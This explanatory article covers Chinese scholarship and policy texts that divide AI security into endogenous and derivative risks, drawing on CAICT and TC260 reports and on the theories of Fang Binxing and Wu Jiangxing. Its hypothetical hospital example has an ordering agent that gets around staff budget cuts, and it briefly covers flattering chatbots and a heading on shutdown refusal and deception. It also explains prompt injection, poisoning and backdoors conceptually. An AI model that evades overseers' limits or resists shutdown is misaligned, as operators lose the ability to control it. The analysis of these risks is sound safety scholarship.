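# Endogenous and derivative AI security in Chinese scholarship

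## What the Chinese terms mean

Chinese writers on AI security often divide the problems into two groups. Endogenous security (内生安全) covers flaws in an AI system's own model, data, algorithms or software. Derivative security (衍生安全) covers harm that AI causes or makes possible elsewhere, to people, society or other technical systems. The distinction appears in engineering theory, think-tank reports, frameworks from a state standards committee and the work of national security scholars. Not all of these writers use the same test to tell the two apart, and some use a different word for one of them.

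### One word for safety and security

安全 (*anquan*) is an everyday word that covers both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese for seat belt (安全带), food safety (食品安全) and the United Nations Security Council (安全理事会), all of which are listed in the online dictionary Chinese Notes. In English, "safety" usually means freedom from accidents and unintended harm, and "security" means protection against someone who intends harm. A translator of 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") therefore has to choose between the two words, even though the Chinese author did not have to.

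The surrounding text often makes clear whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party leadership called for a system to supervise 人工智能安全 in its Third Plenum decision. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, pointed out that the clause appears among provisions on food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. He inferred that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, which makes "safety" the natural translation. The Party's official English version also uses "safety".

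In other passages, the intended sense is less clear. The translator of CESI (2019), a white paper on AI standards from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, judged "security" the better word for most of the text and used it wherever the choice was debatable. Sheehan writes "safety/security" when the sense is unclear, as does Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Jeffrey Ding uses the same form in the title of his translation for ChinAI, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Some Chinese scholars who publish in English also keep both words. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (Wu, Wang and Shi, 2026) uses "security and safety", which it shortens to SS.

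*Anquan* (安全) also has a political sense. In Party usage, national security (国家安全) covers politics, the economy and culture, and Decoding China's *Security*, a reference entry on the term, describes protecting the Party's ruling position as the primary goal of national security. In an interview with the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, Sheehan said that the Party's talk of AI *anquan* had mostly concerned ideology, political stability and content, and that a usage closer to the Western one had begun to appear only around the time of the plenum.

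English usage of "safety" and "security" is not fixed either. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) observe in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that English-language authors sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance, assigns both accidents and misuse to "safety" and keeps "security" for attacks on AI systems themselves, but it accepts that resistance to certain attacks belongs under both. A flaw inside a model is endogenous whether it appears by accident or under attack, so "endogenous" and "derivative" are not Chinese equivalents of "security" and "safety".

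A single document can have two English names. In September 2024 TC260, a national standards committee, published the 人工智能安全治理框架 and titled its own English version *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Xinhua, the state news agency, used "security" in its headline, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), as did a lawyer, Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

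### CAICT and TC260

Two institutions produced many of the policy texts in which the categories appear. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT's reports are advisory. Wei Liang (魏亮), Wei Wei (魏薇) and colleagues wrote *人工智能安全框架* ("AI Security Framework", 2020) under the guidance of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, with partners that included Baidu and Tencent, and offered it to companies as guidance. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI Security Governance Research Report", 2026) also addresses industry's need for a framework for action.

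The Standardization Administration of China formed TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee describes its framework as technical guidance, according to China Daily (2024), and Mark calls the framework non-binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the September 2025 revision as a roadmap for standards.

Standards can have more force than a framework. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) arranges Chinese AI policy in layers, from binding regulation to softer, voluntary measures. But a nominally soft standard becomes binding in practice once a regulator checks products against it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes how this works for chatbots. Before a developer can legally launch a model, it must file (备案) the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator,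 and the model must pass the regulator's standards. The developer must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of risks the developer must guard against, so technical testing also covers the political sense of *anquan*.

### The four category words

The word 内生 joins "inside" (内) and "to be born" or "to grow" (生). Economists use it for an endogenous variable, one whose value the model determines. In writing on AI, endogenous security (内生安全) means security problems that arise from a system's own model, data, algorithm or software. *AI Security*, a book chapter by Gu, Wang, the engineer Fang Binxing and others, examines an AI system's data, framework, algorithm, model and operation for such weaknesses.

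The phrase 内生安全 ("endogenous security") can mislead because the category it names consists mostly of security problems, just as work on "food safety" deals largely with contaminated food. The grammar also allows the phrase to mean a good condition, so some authors, including the engineer Wu Jiangxing, use it for a remedy that designers build into the system.

衍生 means to grow or spread out of something else, and it is also used in the Chinese term for financial derivatives. Derivative security (衍生安全) refers to security problems that AI causes or makes possible outside the AI system. These can include lost jobs, forged videos and car crashes. The word "derivative" does not imply that the problems are minor.

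Application security (应用安全) covers problems that arise when people use, misuse or attack AI. Some authors use the term instead of derivative security, and others treat the two as separate classes. TC260, for instance, divides its 2024 list between risks inherent in the technology and risks in its applications. The word 衍生 (derivative) emphasizes where the effect occurs, while 应用 (application) emphasizes the stage at which the problem starts. English-speaking programmers use "application security" in a different sense, to mean protecting software applications from attack.

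Enabling security (赋能安全) reverses the relation, so that security work benefits from AI as a tool. 赋能 means to give something ability, and some authors prefer 助力, to lend it strength. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a CAICT white paper lists intrusion detection, malware detection, early warning, screening of online content and monitoring of public opinion among such uses. It uses the term "security applications" for AI applied to security, which is different from "application security", a class of risk. Some authors also include the use of AI in attacks, so the category does not always describe something benign.

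### Terms for what goes wrong

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from training, in which developers feed it examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve by some measure. Because the resulting rules come from training and are not written line by line, an AI system can contain faults that no programmer typed in, and attackers have points of entry that ordinary software lacks.

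In data poisoning, an attacker alters training examples or adds false ones, which makes the model learn incorrect patterns. TC260 describes the effect as interference with the model's probability distribution, the pattern of likelihoods from which it produces answers. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker crafts to make a running model produce a wrong output, without changing the model itself. It might be a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice.

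Prompt injection is an attack on systems that follow written instructions. The attacker hides a command in material the system will read, and the system acts on it as though it came from the user. In March 2026 China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned of this danger in OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could manipulate the agent into leaking data.

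Misuse does not require a fault of this kind, because a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as writing phishing emails. In a hallucination, the model produces something untrue and presents it as fact, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a chatbot trained on users' ratings may learn to flatter if users rate flattery highly, even though its developers wanted accuracy. Chinese texts use several terms for misalignment. Ding translates one of CAICT's terms, 价值对齐失效, as "value alignment lapses".

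Loss of control (失控) is harder to define. Roughly, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even authors who discuss the risk at length do not first establish what control is, and they propose to define it in terms of setting and achieving goals. In the bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the military law scholar Li Qiang reports that Chinese writing also lacks an established definition of 失控 for AI. He proposes that control is lost when either the system does not run according to the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene in it.

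American participants in the same unofficial US–China dialogue wrote a parallel list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). It defines loss of control as a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system, and lists misalignment as one possible cause, along with a capability for deception, self-improvement or self-replication. A misaligned system that its operators can still correct is therefore not out of control under the American definition, but it may be under Li's, because his first condition is only that the system has departed from what people intended. Li's glossary also uses 失控 for the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons when extremists obtain it through AI, a danger most English-speaking authors would classify as misuse.

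### A hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a chatbot that answers nurses' questions about medicines. A nurse asks for the dose of a heart drug, and the chatbot states ten times the correct amount. The nurse follows the answer, and the overdose injures the patient. Another AI program monitors the hospital's computer network for signs of a break-in.

The hospital's network monitor is an example of enabling security, because it uses AI to do security work. The overdose is harder to classify because three labels fit the facts. An engineer who traces the error to a number the model hallucinated will call it an endogenous security problem. A patient-safety officer who looks at the error's effects will call it derivative, because the injured person is outside the system. Someone who sorts by stage will call it application security, because nothing happened until a nurse used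 the chatbot.

Official lists contain the same overlap. TC260 lists hallucination among the inherent risks of models and algorithms, and again among the risks in applications, as a threat to users' personal safety in fields that include diagnosis and treatment. The repetition does little harm in a list of warnings, since a developer simply reads about the problem twice. But anyone counting incidents, or dividing duties between a developer and a hospital, needs a rule for deciding which category the overdose belongs in. The table applies two possible rules to variants of the invented case.

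| What happens | Sorted by where the fault lies | Sorted by where the harm lands |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot hallucinates a dose and the patient is injured | Endogenous | Derivative |
| An attacker poisons the training data; a pharmacist catches the wrong dose in time | Endogenous | Endogenous: the damage stays in the model |
| A visitor uses accurate answers from the chatbot to plan a poisoning, and carries it out | Derivative: the model's answers are correct | Derivative |
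| An intruder disguises network traffic so that the AI monitor misses it, then steals patient records | Endogenous, in the monitor | Derivative |

Two of the four rows change category depending on which rule is applied. The poisoning plot seems to stay in one category, but an engineer could object that a sound model would have refused to answer, which would make the fault endogenous. The last row is also complicated, because a tool that belongs to enabling security turned out to have an endogenous weakness. The label applies to a system in a particular role, and one system can have several roles.

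Loss of control is harder to classify under these rules than a wrong dose. The overdose might already count as loss of control under Li's first condition, since the chatbot did not do what anyone intended, but it does not count under the American definition, since the staff can still switch the chatbot off. Suppose the hospital replaces the chatbot with an agent that orders medicines. In training, the agent has learned to keep the shelves full above all else, and when the staff try to cut its budget, it finds ways around them. No attacker or misuse is involved. The agent's goal came from training, inside the system, but the wasted money and the staff's loss of authority are outside it, so it is unclear whether the risk is endogenous or derivative.

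## Engineering theory: Fang Binxing and Wu Jiangxing

Fang Binxing (方滨兴), a network security specialist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, distinguished endogenous from derivative security in his 2020 book 人工智能安全 ("AI Security") and in a lecture posted online that June, 人工智能安全之我见 ("My View of AI Security"). Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴), a communications engineer based in Zhengzhou, also writes about 内生安全 ("endogenous security"), but in his theory the phrase can mean either a way of building systems or the flaws those systems must withstand.

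### Fang's scheme

Fang distinguishes two effects that any new technology can have on security. It has an enabling effect (赋能) when people can use it for security work, and an accompanying effect (伴生) when it brings security problems with it. He divides the accompanying problems into endogenous security (内生安全) and derivative security (衍生安全).

In this scheme, a drone has an enabling effect when police use it to search for a missing person. It has an endogenous security problem if a stranger can take over its radio link, and a derivative one if it strays into the path of an airliner while every part of it works properly.

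Fang's English-language book *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (2025) covers "AI for security", "AI security" and "AI safety", which correspond to enabling, endogenous and derivative security. The 2020 Chinese title uses the single word 安全 for all three. In the English book, "AI safety" therefore refers to preventing harm outside the AI system. English-speaking researchers usually define AI safety more broadly and include dangerous flaws inside a model, even if they have not yet hurt anyone.

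In their chapter on AI security in the same book, Gu and colleagues call the endogenous category "AI intrinsic security". They define it as vulnerability in any of a system's components that would cause security problems in the system.

Their definition joins a cause, a weak component, to an effect, an insecure system. If a thief exploits a software bug to copy a hospital's chatbot, both the cause and the effect are inside the system, so the problem is clearly endogenous. The hospital overdose has a cause inside the system but its most serious effect outside, so the definition does not settle which single label it should have.

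The hospital chatbot has all five components that Gu and colleagues examine. Its data would include the drug records the model learned from, which an attacker could falsify. The framework is the software library developers use to build and run the model. The algorithm is the learning procedure, and the model is its result. Operation concerns the running service, which an intruder could enter through a badly protected administrator's account, for instance.

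The list has no separate entry for a system's goal. The hospital agent learned to keep the shelves full above all else, and that goal came from the data, the algorithm and the model together. An engineer who regards an unwanted goal as a vulnerability could therefore file it under any of the three. But security engineers normally use "vulnerability" for a weakness that someone can exploit, and the agent can overspend without anyone exploiting it.

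Fang later applied his categories to real events in a co-authored study of 523 cases (2026).

### Runaway AI and the safety hoop

Fang calls an AI system that acts a 人工智能行为体, translated in his English book as "artificial intelligence actant" (AIA). Chinese writers on international relations use 行为体 for an "actor", such as a state or an international organisation. The word draws attention to what a system can do. A chatbot that only displays text affects a patient through the nurse who reads it and may notice a mistake, but an agent that can place orders or move a vehicle does not need a person to carry out its decisions.

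According to its publisher, Fang's book analyses the security problems that such agents may cause, proposes a "safely hoop" as a solution and describes methods for assessing and detecting agents. The publisher lists this material after the three categories and does not assign it to any of them. Under the scheme, a runaway agent fits derivative security best, since the people it injures and the money it wastes are outside the system. It would also fit endogenous security if investigators traced the behaviour to a weakness in a component of the system.

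The hoop's Chinese name is 保险箍. A 箍 is a band that holds something together, like a barrel hoop, and 保险 appears in the words for fuse (保险丝) and strongbox (保险箱). Chinese readers may also think of the 紧箍, the metal band in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens around the Monkey King's head when his master recites a spell. These associations suggest a limit that people place on an agent from outside, whatever the agent's goal.

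An advantage of an outside limit is that people can generally impose it without knowing why an agent misbehaves. Suppose the hospital's bank refuses any order that would take the month's spending above a fixed total. The ordering agent may still try to fill the shelves, but it cannot overspend, and no one has had to examine its training. The limit works only if it covers the relevant actions and the agent cannot change it. A spending cap stored in a file that the agent can edit would be much weaker than one that the bank enforces. An agent might also cause harm while staying under the cap, for instance by ordering too much of a cheap drug and too little of an expensive one.

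In *The Future of AI Security*, the closing chapter of the English book, Gu and Fang (2025) word the two kinds of accompanying problem differently. They ask whether advances in information technology will bring a perfect solution for AI security, whereas for AI safety they ask how to prevent and control threats. This wording is consistent with the idea of a hoop, which contains an agent without repairing it. However, the chapter's title shows that they too sometimes use "AI security" for the whole subject.

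### Flaws that accompany a function

Wu's theory begins with the claim that some flaws inevitably accompany a system's functions. Remote updating, for example, lets a manufacturer repair a device, but the same channel could let an intruder in. The manufacturer can guard the channel but cannot eliminate the danger without giving up remote repair.

A machine learning model, for example, is useful because it can respond to inputs outside its training data. Its developers cannot check every such input in advance, so some will produce wrong answers, and an attacker can search for those inputs. More testing will reduce their number but cannot show that none remain. Wu concludes that a defence should not depend on engineers finding every flaw before an attacker does.

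This reasoning explains why 内生安全 has two senses in Wu's work. When he discusses the flaws, he usually writes the full phrase 内生安全问题, "endogenous security problems". Without 问题 ("problems"), the phrase can mean security that arises from a system's design, much as immunity arises within a body. A reader of Fang would take an instruction to strengthen 内生安全 to mean reducing an AI system's weaknesses, while a reader of Wu could take it as advice to adopt a structure that keeps working despite them.

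Huang, Zheng and Shang (2023) applied the theory of endogenous safety and security to AI in *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety*. The paper came from Fudan University and the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological R&D Center in Zhengzhou, where Wu developed his theory. It divides the endogenous problems of AI systems into common problems, individual problems and what it calls generalized functional safety problems.

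Common problems are those that AI shares with other computer systems, because a model runs on ordinary software and hardware. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation by the Chinese security company 360, which found more than 150 vulnerabilities in seven machine-learning frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. The company found over 200 more in the supply chain, the outside software that such frameworks depend on. The paper also cites vulnerabilities in Nvidia's graphics processors that the University of California, Riverside, disclosed in 2022 and that could endanger users' privacy.

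Individual problems are specific to AI algorithms and models. They include adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by planting a hidden response in a model, then triggers it later under chosen conditions. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they don't include the triggering condition. Huang and colleagues note that such attacks are hard to find and trace.

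Generalized functional safety (广义功能安全) concerns consequences. In engineering, functional safety means that equipment performs its protective function when it should. For example, a machine stops when someone opens its guard. Huang and colleagues extend the idea to cover deliberate attacks as well as random failures. They do so because AI now operates in factories, transport and medicine, where an attacker who exploits a common or individual flaw can interfere with what the equipment does.

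This third class makes Wu's endogenous category broader than Fang's. Suppose someone puts stickers on a road sign, and a self-driving car misreads the sign and hits a pedestrian. Under Fang's scheme, the weakness in the car's vision model is endogenous and the injury is derivative. Huang and colleagues would count the weakness as an individual problem and the car's dangerous behaviour as a generalized functional safety problem, and both belong to endogenous safety and security. In papers from Wu's school, 内生安全 may therefore include physical harm.

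The broader category is useful to engineers trying to keep a machine working. A car's designers need it to stop safely whether dirt or an attacker has obscured the road sign, and the same protection may work in both cases. The category is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the car's maker or someone else should prevent an injury, because it groups the flaw with its result.

### Dynamic heterogeneous redundancy

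Wu proposes a structure called dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (动态异构冗余). Redundancy means several components do the same job, and heterogeneous means engineers have built them differently. A distributor sends each request to all the components, and a comparator checks their answers and normally passes on the majority answer. If a component disagrees with the others, a controller can take it out of service, clean it or replace it with one from a reserve. The controller can also change components on a schedule, which makes the structure dynamic and gives an attacker less time to study each combination.

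The approach is the basis of what Wu calls mimic defence (拟态防御). Huang and colleagues, who call it "Mimicry Defense", trace the inspiration to behavioural mimicry in biology. A system whose components change is harder for an intruder to map, much as an animal that changes its appearance is harder for a predator to recognise.

The main argument for the design is that it can stop an attack through a flaw the defenders do not know about. Suppose three programs calculate a drug dose, and an intruder uses an unpublished bug in one of them to change its result from 5 milligrams to 50. The other two programs do not contain the bug and still return 5. The comparator rejects the 50 without any information about the bug, and staff can see from the disagreement which program to inspect. A conventional scanner that searches for known attacks would miss this one.

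Wu bases the argument on what he calls the axiom of relative correctness (相对正确公理). It holds that everyone has some shortcomings, but that people who do the same task independently will very rarely make the same mistake in the same place at the same time. Independence is essential because if three students copy from the same faulty textbook, their agreement does not make the answer more likely to be right.

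Whether the components of an AI system fail independently depends on the layer in which the flaw lies. Running one model on three different frameworks would help a hospital guard against a bug in one framework, which Huang and colleagues would call a common problem. An adversarial example would still succeed, because the model would misread the same input on all three. To guard against that, the hospital would need models that were trained differently. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, particularly those that learned from similar data, so models from three vendors may still make the same mistake.

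Comparison has other limits. If an intruder exploits a graphics processor to read patients' data, every model may still return the correct answer, and the comparator will detect nothing wrong. Running three systems could even add places where data can leak. Answers in ordinary language are also hard to compare because two correct answers rarely match word for word. The comparator must determine whether they mean the same thing, and if it uses a language model to do so, that model is another component that can fail.

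### The arithmetic of voting

The benefit of voting depends heavily on whether the models err independently. If three models answer the same questions and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A wrong answer can win the vote only if at least two models are wrong, so the probability that one wins is at most 0.725%.

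The vote is therefore wrong at most about 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a single model. The figure is a maximum because two wrong models may give different answers. If one model outputs 50 milligrams, another 500 and the third the correct 5, no answer has a majority, and the system can refer the question to a pharmacist.

Disagreement is also fairly common in this example. All three models are right on about 86% of the questions, so at least one is wrong on the other 14%. In most of those cases the two correct models outvote the third. A hospital that had a person check every disagreement would review about one question in seven. Accepting every majority answer would avoid this work but let through wrong answers on up to 0.7% of questions.

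The benefit shrinks when some errors have a common cause. In the table below, each model is still wrong on 5% of questions, but on a certain share of questions all the models give the same wrong answer. Their remaining errors are independent.

| Questions on which all models share an error | Wrong majority with three models | Wrong majority with five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 0.7% | At most 0.1% |
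| 1% | At most 1.5% | At most 1.1% |
| 2.5% | At most 2.7% | At most 2.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

If only one in five of a model's errors is shared, the maximum rate for three models doubles, from about 0.7% to 1.5%. Adding two more models reduces the independent errors, but the total cannot fall below the 1% that all the models share. If every error is shared, three models are no more accurate than one.

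These percentages describe ordinary questions, but an attacker chooses questions deliberately. An attacker who can obtain copies of the models, or close substitutes, can search in private for an input that misleads at least two of them and then use only that input. A low error rate on ordinary questions does not measure how long that search would take. Changing the components may force the attacker to start again, provided that the replacements do not have the same weakness.

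The figures also change when a system makes many decisions in a row. If an agent needs 100 correct decisions to complete a task, and errors are independent at every step, a single model with a 5% error rate would make at least one mistake in more than 99% of attempts. If three such models voted independently at each step, the chance of at least one wrong majority could still be as high as 52%. Voting would be a large improvement, but the agent would still need some way to notice and undo a mistake.

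### A goal that the models share

Misalignment can produce the kind of shared error that voting does not remove. For example, three companies could build chatbots with different code and hardware but train them all on users' ratings, and each chatbot could learn to flatter users by telling them that they are right.

Suppose 5% of the questions contain a mistaken belief. All three chatbots confirm the mistake on those questions and answer the rest correctly. Each has an error rate of 5%, the same as the independent models in the earlier calculation, but the vote is also wrong 5% of the time, and always unanimously. A tester who recorded only each chatbot's average accuracy would miss this difference, and would have to compare which questions the chatbots got wrong.

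Wu's design partly addresses this objection, because engineers are meant to choose components that differ from one another and to replace them over time. To protect against a shared goal, the models would have to differ in what they learned to pursue. One company might train its model on the judgments of experts who do not know what the user believes. That model could disagree with the two flattering chatbots and draw attention to the problem, even though it would lose the vote. Replacing one flattering chatbot with another trained on similar ratings would not change the result.

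Redundancy is more useful when models have different unwanted goals. Suppose there are three versions of the hospital's ordering agent. One tries to keep the shelves full, another tries to spend as little as possible, and a third does what the hospital intended. When the budget falls, the first orders 100 boxes of a drug, the second orders none, and the third orders 40. No two agree, so the comparator can stop the order and refer it to a person. If all three had learned to keep the shelves full, they would all have ordered 100 boxes and the comparator would have approved the order.

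A comparator can measure whether models agree, but it cannot determine whether their shared answer is what people wanted. Someone has to supply a standard for that from outside the group, such as a pharmacist's judgment or a spending limit. The bank's monthly cap from the earlier example would block an excessive order even if all three agents supported it. An external restraint like the one Fang's hoop suggests could therefore protect against some shared goals that voting would miss, while voting could catch faults that stay within the restraint's limits.

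Some harms involve no incorrect output for a comparator to catch. Huang and colleagues warn that generative models can write phishing emails and produce disinformation for criminals. If three models each write a persuasive phishing email, all three have correctly done what was asked, and choosing the majority version does not make it less dangerous. Designers could require the models to refuse such requests, but the protection would then depend on that rule, and the vote would only check whether the models follow it.

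The same paper describes a gradual transfer of thinking from the human brain to a "digital brain" of AI systems. People first hand over perception, then understanding and learning, and finally decisions and imagination, at which point machines take on the task of changing the world. Huang and colleagues also list over-reliance on AI and reduced human agency among AI's security problems. People could lose control of decisions in this way even if no attacker interfered and every component gave an accurate answer. Redundancy might speed up the transfer, because people have less reason to keep making decisions themselves when a system rarely makes mistakes.

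## CAICT reports from 2018 to 2026

CAICT's early classifications of AI risk do not distinguish between endogenous and derivative security. The 2020 framework uses the term 内生安全 ("endogenous security") without "derivative security", and CAICT organised its reports of December 2024 and January 2026 around both terms. It has classed loss of control as endogenous since 2020, but has changed what it means by "loss of control".

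### Six kinds of risk in 2018

CAICT's 2018 white paper divides AI security into three dimensions: risks, applications (which other authors call enabling security) and management. It identifies six kinds of risk. Management covers law, standards, technical methods, assessment, training and what DigiChina translates as "controllable ecology".

| Kind of risk | What CAICT puts under it |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Flaws and backdoors in networks and learning frameworks; malicious use of AI that endangers networks |
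| Data security | Biased training data, tampering, private data that AI exposes |
| Algorithm security | Faulty design and decisions, black-box algorithms, defective models |
| Information security | AI in the spread of information; content on smart products |
| Societal security | Structural unemployment, damage to ethics, physical injury |
| National security | Dangers to the military and the political system |

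These kinds do not correspond to the later distinction between endogenous and derivative security. Cybersecurity, for example, includes both a backdoor in a learning framework, which is a flaw inside an AI system, and an AI-assisted attack on someone else's network, which does its damage outside the system. CAICT comes closer to the distinction when it traces the risks to two sources, the immaturity of the technology and people's malicious use of it. It also expects risks in cyberspace to spread to society, the economy and politics as AI becomes part of ordinary industry.

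The six kinds do not include loss of control. The word "controllable" appears, but it refers to China's control over its own technology, not an operator's ability to stop a running system. CAICT wants "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms so that the country escapes a "stranglehold" on the foundations of AI.

CAICT came closest to discussing misalignment in its recommendations on ethics, where it proposed to "improve the consistency of AI with human values", alongside advice to avoid an arms race and share the wealth that AI creates. It wanted ethical norms to constrain research goals and the conduct of designers and developers, so it treated consistency with human values as a requirement for people and did not list a lack of consistency as a risk.

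### Risks to AI and risks from AI in 2019

CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* ("AI Data Security White Paper", 2019) deals only with data, and its division looks more like the later pair. It has three groups:

- Risks that AI itself faces (自身面临): poisoned training data, abnormal data while a system runs, theft of models and reconstruction of the data behind them, and flaws in open-source learning frameworks.
- Risks that the application of AI causes (应用导致): excessive collection of personal data, bias and discrimination, abuse of data, AI-assisted data theft, and deepfakes.
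- Governance problems that the application of AI aggravates (应用加剧): disputes over who owns data, and unlawful transfers of data across borders.

CAICT says attackers can poison an AI system by corrupting its training samples or by sending false information through the channel a running system uses to learn from its users.

CAICT lists adversarial examples under abnormal data. In April 2019, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium found that a printed pattern could hide a person from an AI video surveillance system. The same heading covers a fatal crash in which Tesla's driving system failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky. The crash was an accident, so the first group is not limited to attacks. CAICT classified the crash by its cause, although the victim was outside the system.

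CAICT put bias in the second group because of its effect on people. For example, hiring software from the American company Kronos made it harder for women and ethnic minorities to find work. But CAICT also notes that training data taken from the Chinese internet over-represents young adults and richer regions, which is a fault in what the model learned from. Under the rule used for the Tesla crash, biased training data would have belonged in the first group.

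The third group covers problems that existed before AI. Huawei and Tencent, for example, had already quarrelled over data, and CAICT argues that AI makes such data more valuable and the quarrels worse. The later pair of categories has no separate place for such problems.

None of the three groups is called 内生 or 衍生, and none has an entry for misalignment or loss of control. The closest case is an autonomous weapon that fires because an enemy has fed it disguised information. CAICT calls this danger devastating, but it does not come from a goal the weapon acquired in training.

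### Endogenous security without its partner in 2020

Wei and colleagues use 内生安全 to set the scope of the December 2020 framework. It covers risks in AI infrastructure, such as open-source frameworks and public datasets, and in design and development. It also covers loss of control (失控) over an application's behaviour and decisions, but only when a flaw in the infrastructure or design directly causes it. Wei and colleagues leave harm from abuse or malicious use mainly to law and regulation.

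That boundary suits a document for companies, which can repair their own software but cannot control what every user does. Wei and colleagues describe the excluded harms as risks to the physical world, the state and society, and do not use 衍生安全, the name Fang gave them in his book of the same year. They don't keep strictly to the boundary, since they include tools for detecting malicious applications and use deepfakes as one of their three worked examples.

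The framework also uses 内生安全 in more than one sense. In the statement of scope, the term refers to a group of risks. Elsewhere, Wei and colleagues write of raising an application's 内生安全 and of guaranteeing it as a fundamental goal, which resembles Wu's use of the term for a remedy.

Wei and colleagues' framework includes misalignment but doesn't name it. Among the risks of design and development, they list the case in which an algorithm fails to achieve what its designers intended and behaves uncontrollably. For example, a designer might define the wrong objective function, the measure of success that the algorithm tries to improve, and the algorithm then harms its surroundings while carrying out its task. The hospital's ordering agent would be an example if its developers had rewarded it only for keeping the shelves full.

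They use 失控 more broadly when describing the dangers than when setting the scope. Under a heading about loss of control in applications, they list pollution from faulty or hacked industrial systems, injuries from self-driving cars and medical robots, and forged videos of political leaders that might set off unrest. In the last example, the consequences get out of control, though the forger may have full control of the software. The statement of scope excludes that case as misuse.

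One of the framework's six goals is for functions to be "reliable and controllable" (可靠可控), meaning that a system behaves as expected under specified conditions and a human operator stays in charge. Wei and colleagues name adversarial examples and backdoors as the threats to this goal. Their protections include access limits, isolation between modules, emergency cut-offs and monitoring. A self-driving car, for example, would hand control back to a person when it met danger. These protections all assume that the system will not resist being cut off.

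They also grade a company's defences in five steps, adapted from a 2015 cybersecurity model by Robert M. Lee: secure architecture, passive defence, active defence, threat intelligence and lawful counter-attack. Active defence includes analysing incidents in which a system's behaviour gets out of control. Wei and colleagues judged that recent advances could support only the first two steps, so companies had little technical help for such incidents.

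Research at the time concentrated on attacks. Wei and colleagues used an academic search engine to count papers on seven active topics, none of which was about a model's goals. Adversarial examples had the most papers, with 17,370, followed by data poisoning with 13,100.

### The full pair in December 2024

A section heading in CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report", 2024) describes 内生安全 and 衍生安全 as intricately interwoven. CAICT's institute for AI research produced the report, whereas its institute for security research had led the 2019 and 2020 documents. The 2024 report builds on CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with JD Explore Academy, and adopts guiding principles that include controllability, transparency and clear responsibility.

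In this report, endogenous security is mainly technical and covers data, algorithms and models, software, and infrastructure. The risks include poisoned or badly labelled training data, unexplainable models, prompt injection, stolen model weights, and backdoors in computing equipment. As an example, CAICT cites vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2024 in open-source projects such as LocalAI. Some of these vulnerabilities could let an attacker run code remotely.

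Derivative security mainly concerns how AI is applied, and CAICT groups the risks by how far the harm reaches. Risks to individuals and organisations include leaked secrets and fraud, such as a deepfake scam in Hong Kong that cost HK$200 million. Risks to the state and society include disinformation and changes in employment. Risks to humanity as a whole include AI's energy consumption and its misuse for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

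According to CAICT, derivative problems arise when endogenous risks extend outwards as people interact with AI. This describes data leaks well, such as when a user extracts private records that a developer failed to remove from the training data. But it is a poor description of energy use and misuse, because a model without any defect still needs electricity and can still be misused.

CAICT gives loss of control (失控) and wrong decisions as examples of endogenous problems, and says that both lead to "operational risk" (操作性风险). It says that derivative problems, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, may do greater harm as the use of AI spreads. Yet a few pages later it cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, as warning that misuse or unintended loss of control of the most advanced models could be catastrophic.

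CAICT does not reconcile the two. A catastrophic loss of control would affect all of humanity, but CAICT does not list it at that level because it uses those levels only for derivative harm. Its detailed list of endogenous problems also omits misaligned goals and deception by a model.

CAICT also uses the categories to set out what companies should do. It tells them to look for risks in a system's "own technical layer" (自身技术层) and in the "derivative application layer" (衍生应用层). Technology suppliers are to look after data, models, software and infrastructure, and companies that build products on the technology are to monitor how those products behave in use. For the technical layer, CAICT prescribes specific measures such as simulated attacks, encryption of model weights and scans for backdoors. Its advice on identifying derivative risks is a single sentence that recommends assessing them,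 detecting abnormal behaviour and reviewing each stage of development and use.

### Shutdown refusal and deception in January 2026

CAICT's 2026 report on AI security governance keeps the division between endogenous and derivative security and puts much more under endogenous security. It groups the additions under three developments: models are harder to interpret, their abilities are growing, and attackers are gaining on defenders. Growing ability brings hallucination, and CAICT's own tests found hallucinations in more than 10% of cases for language models and more than 30% for models that also handle images or sound.

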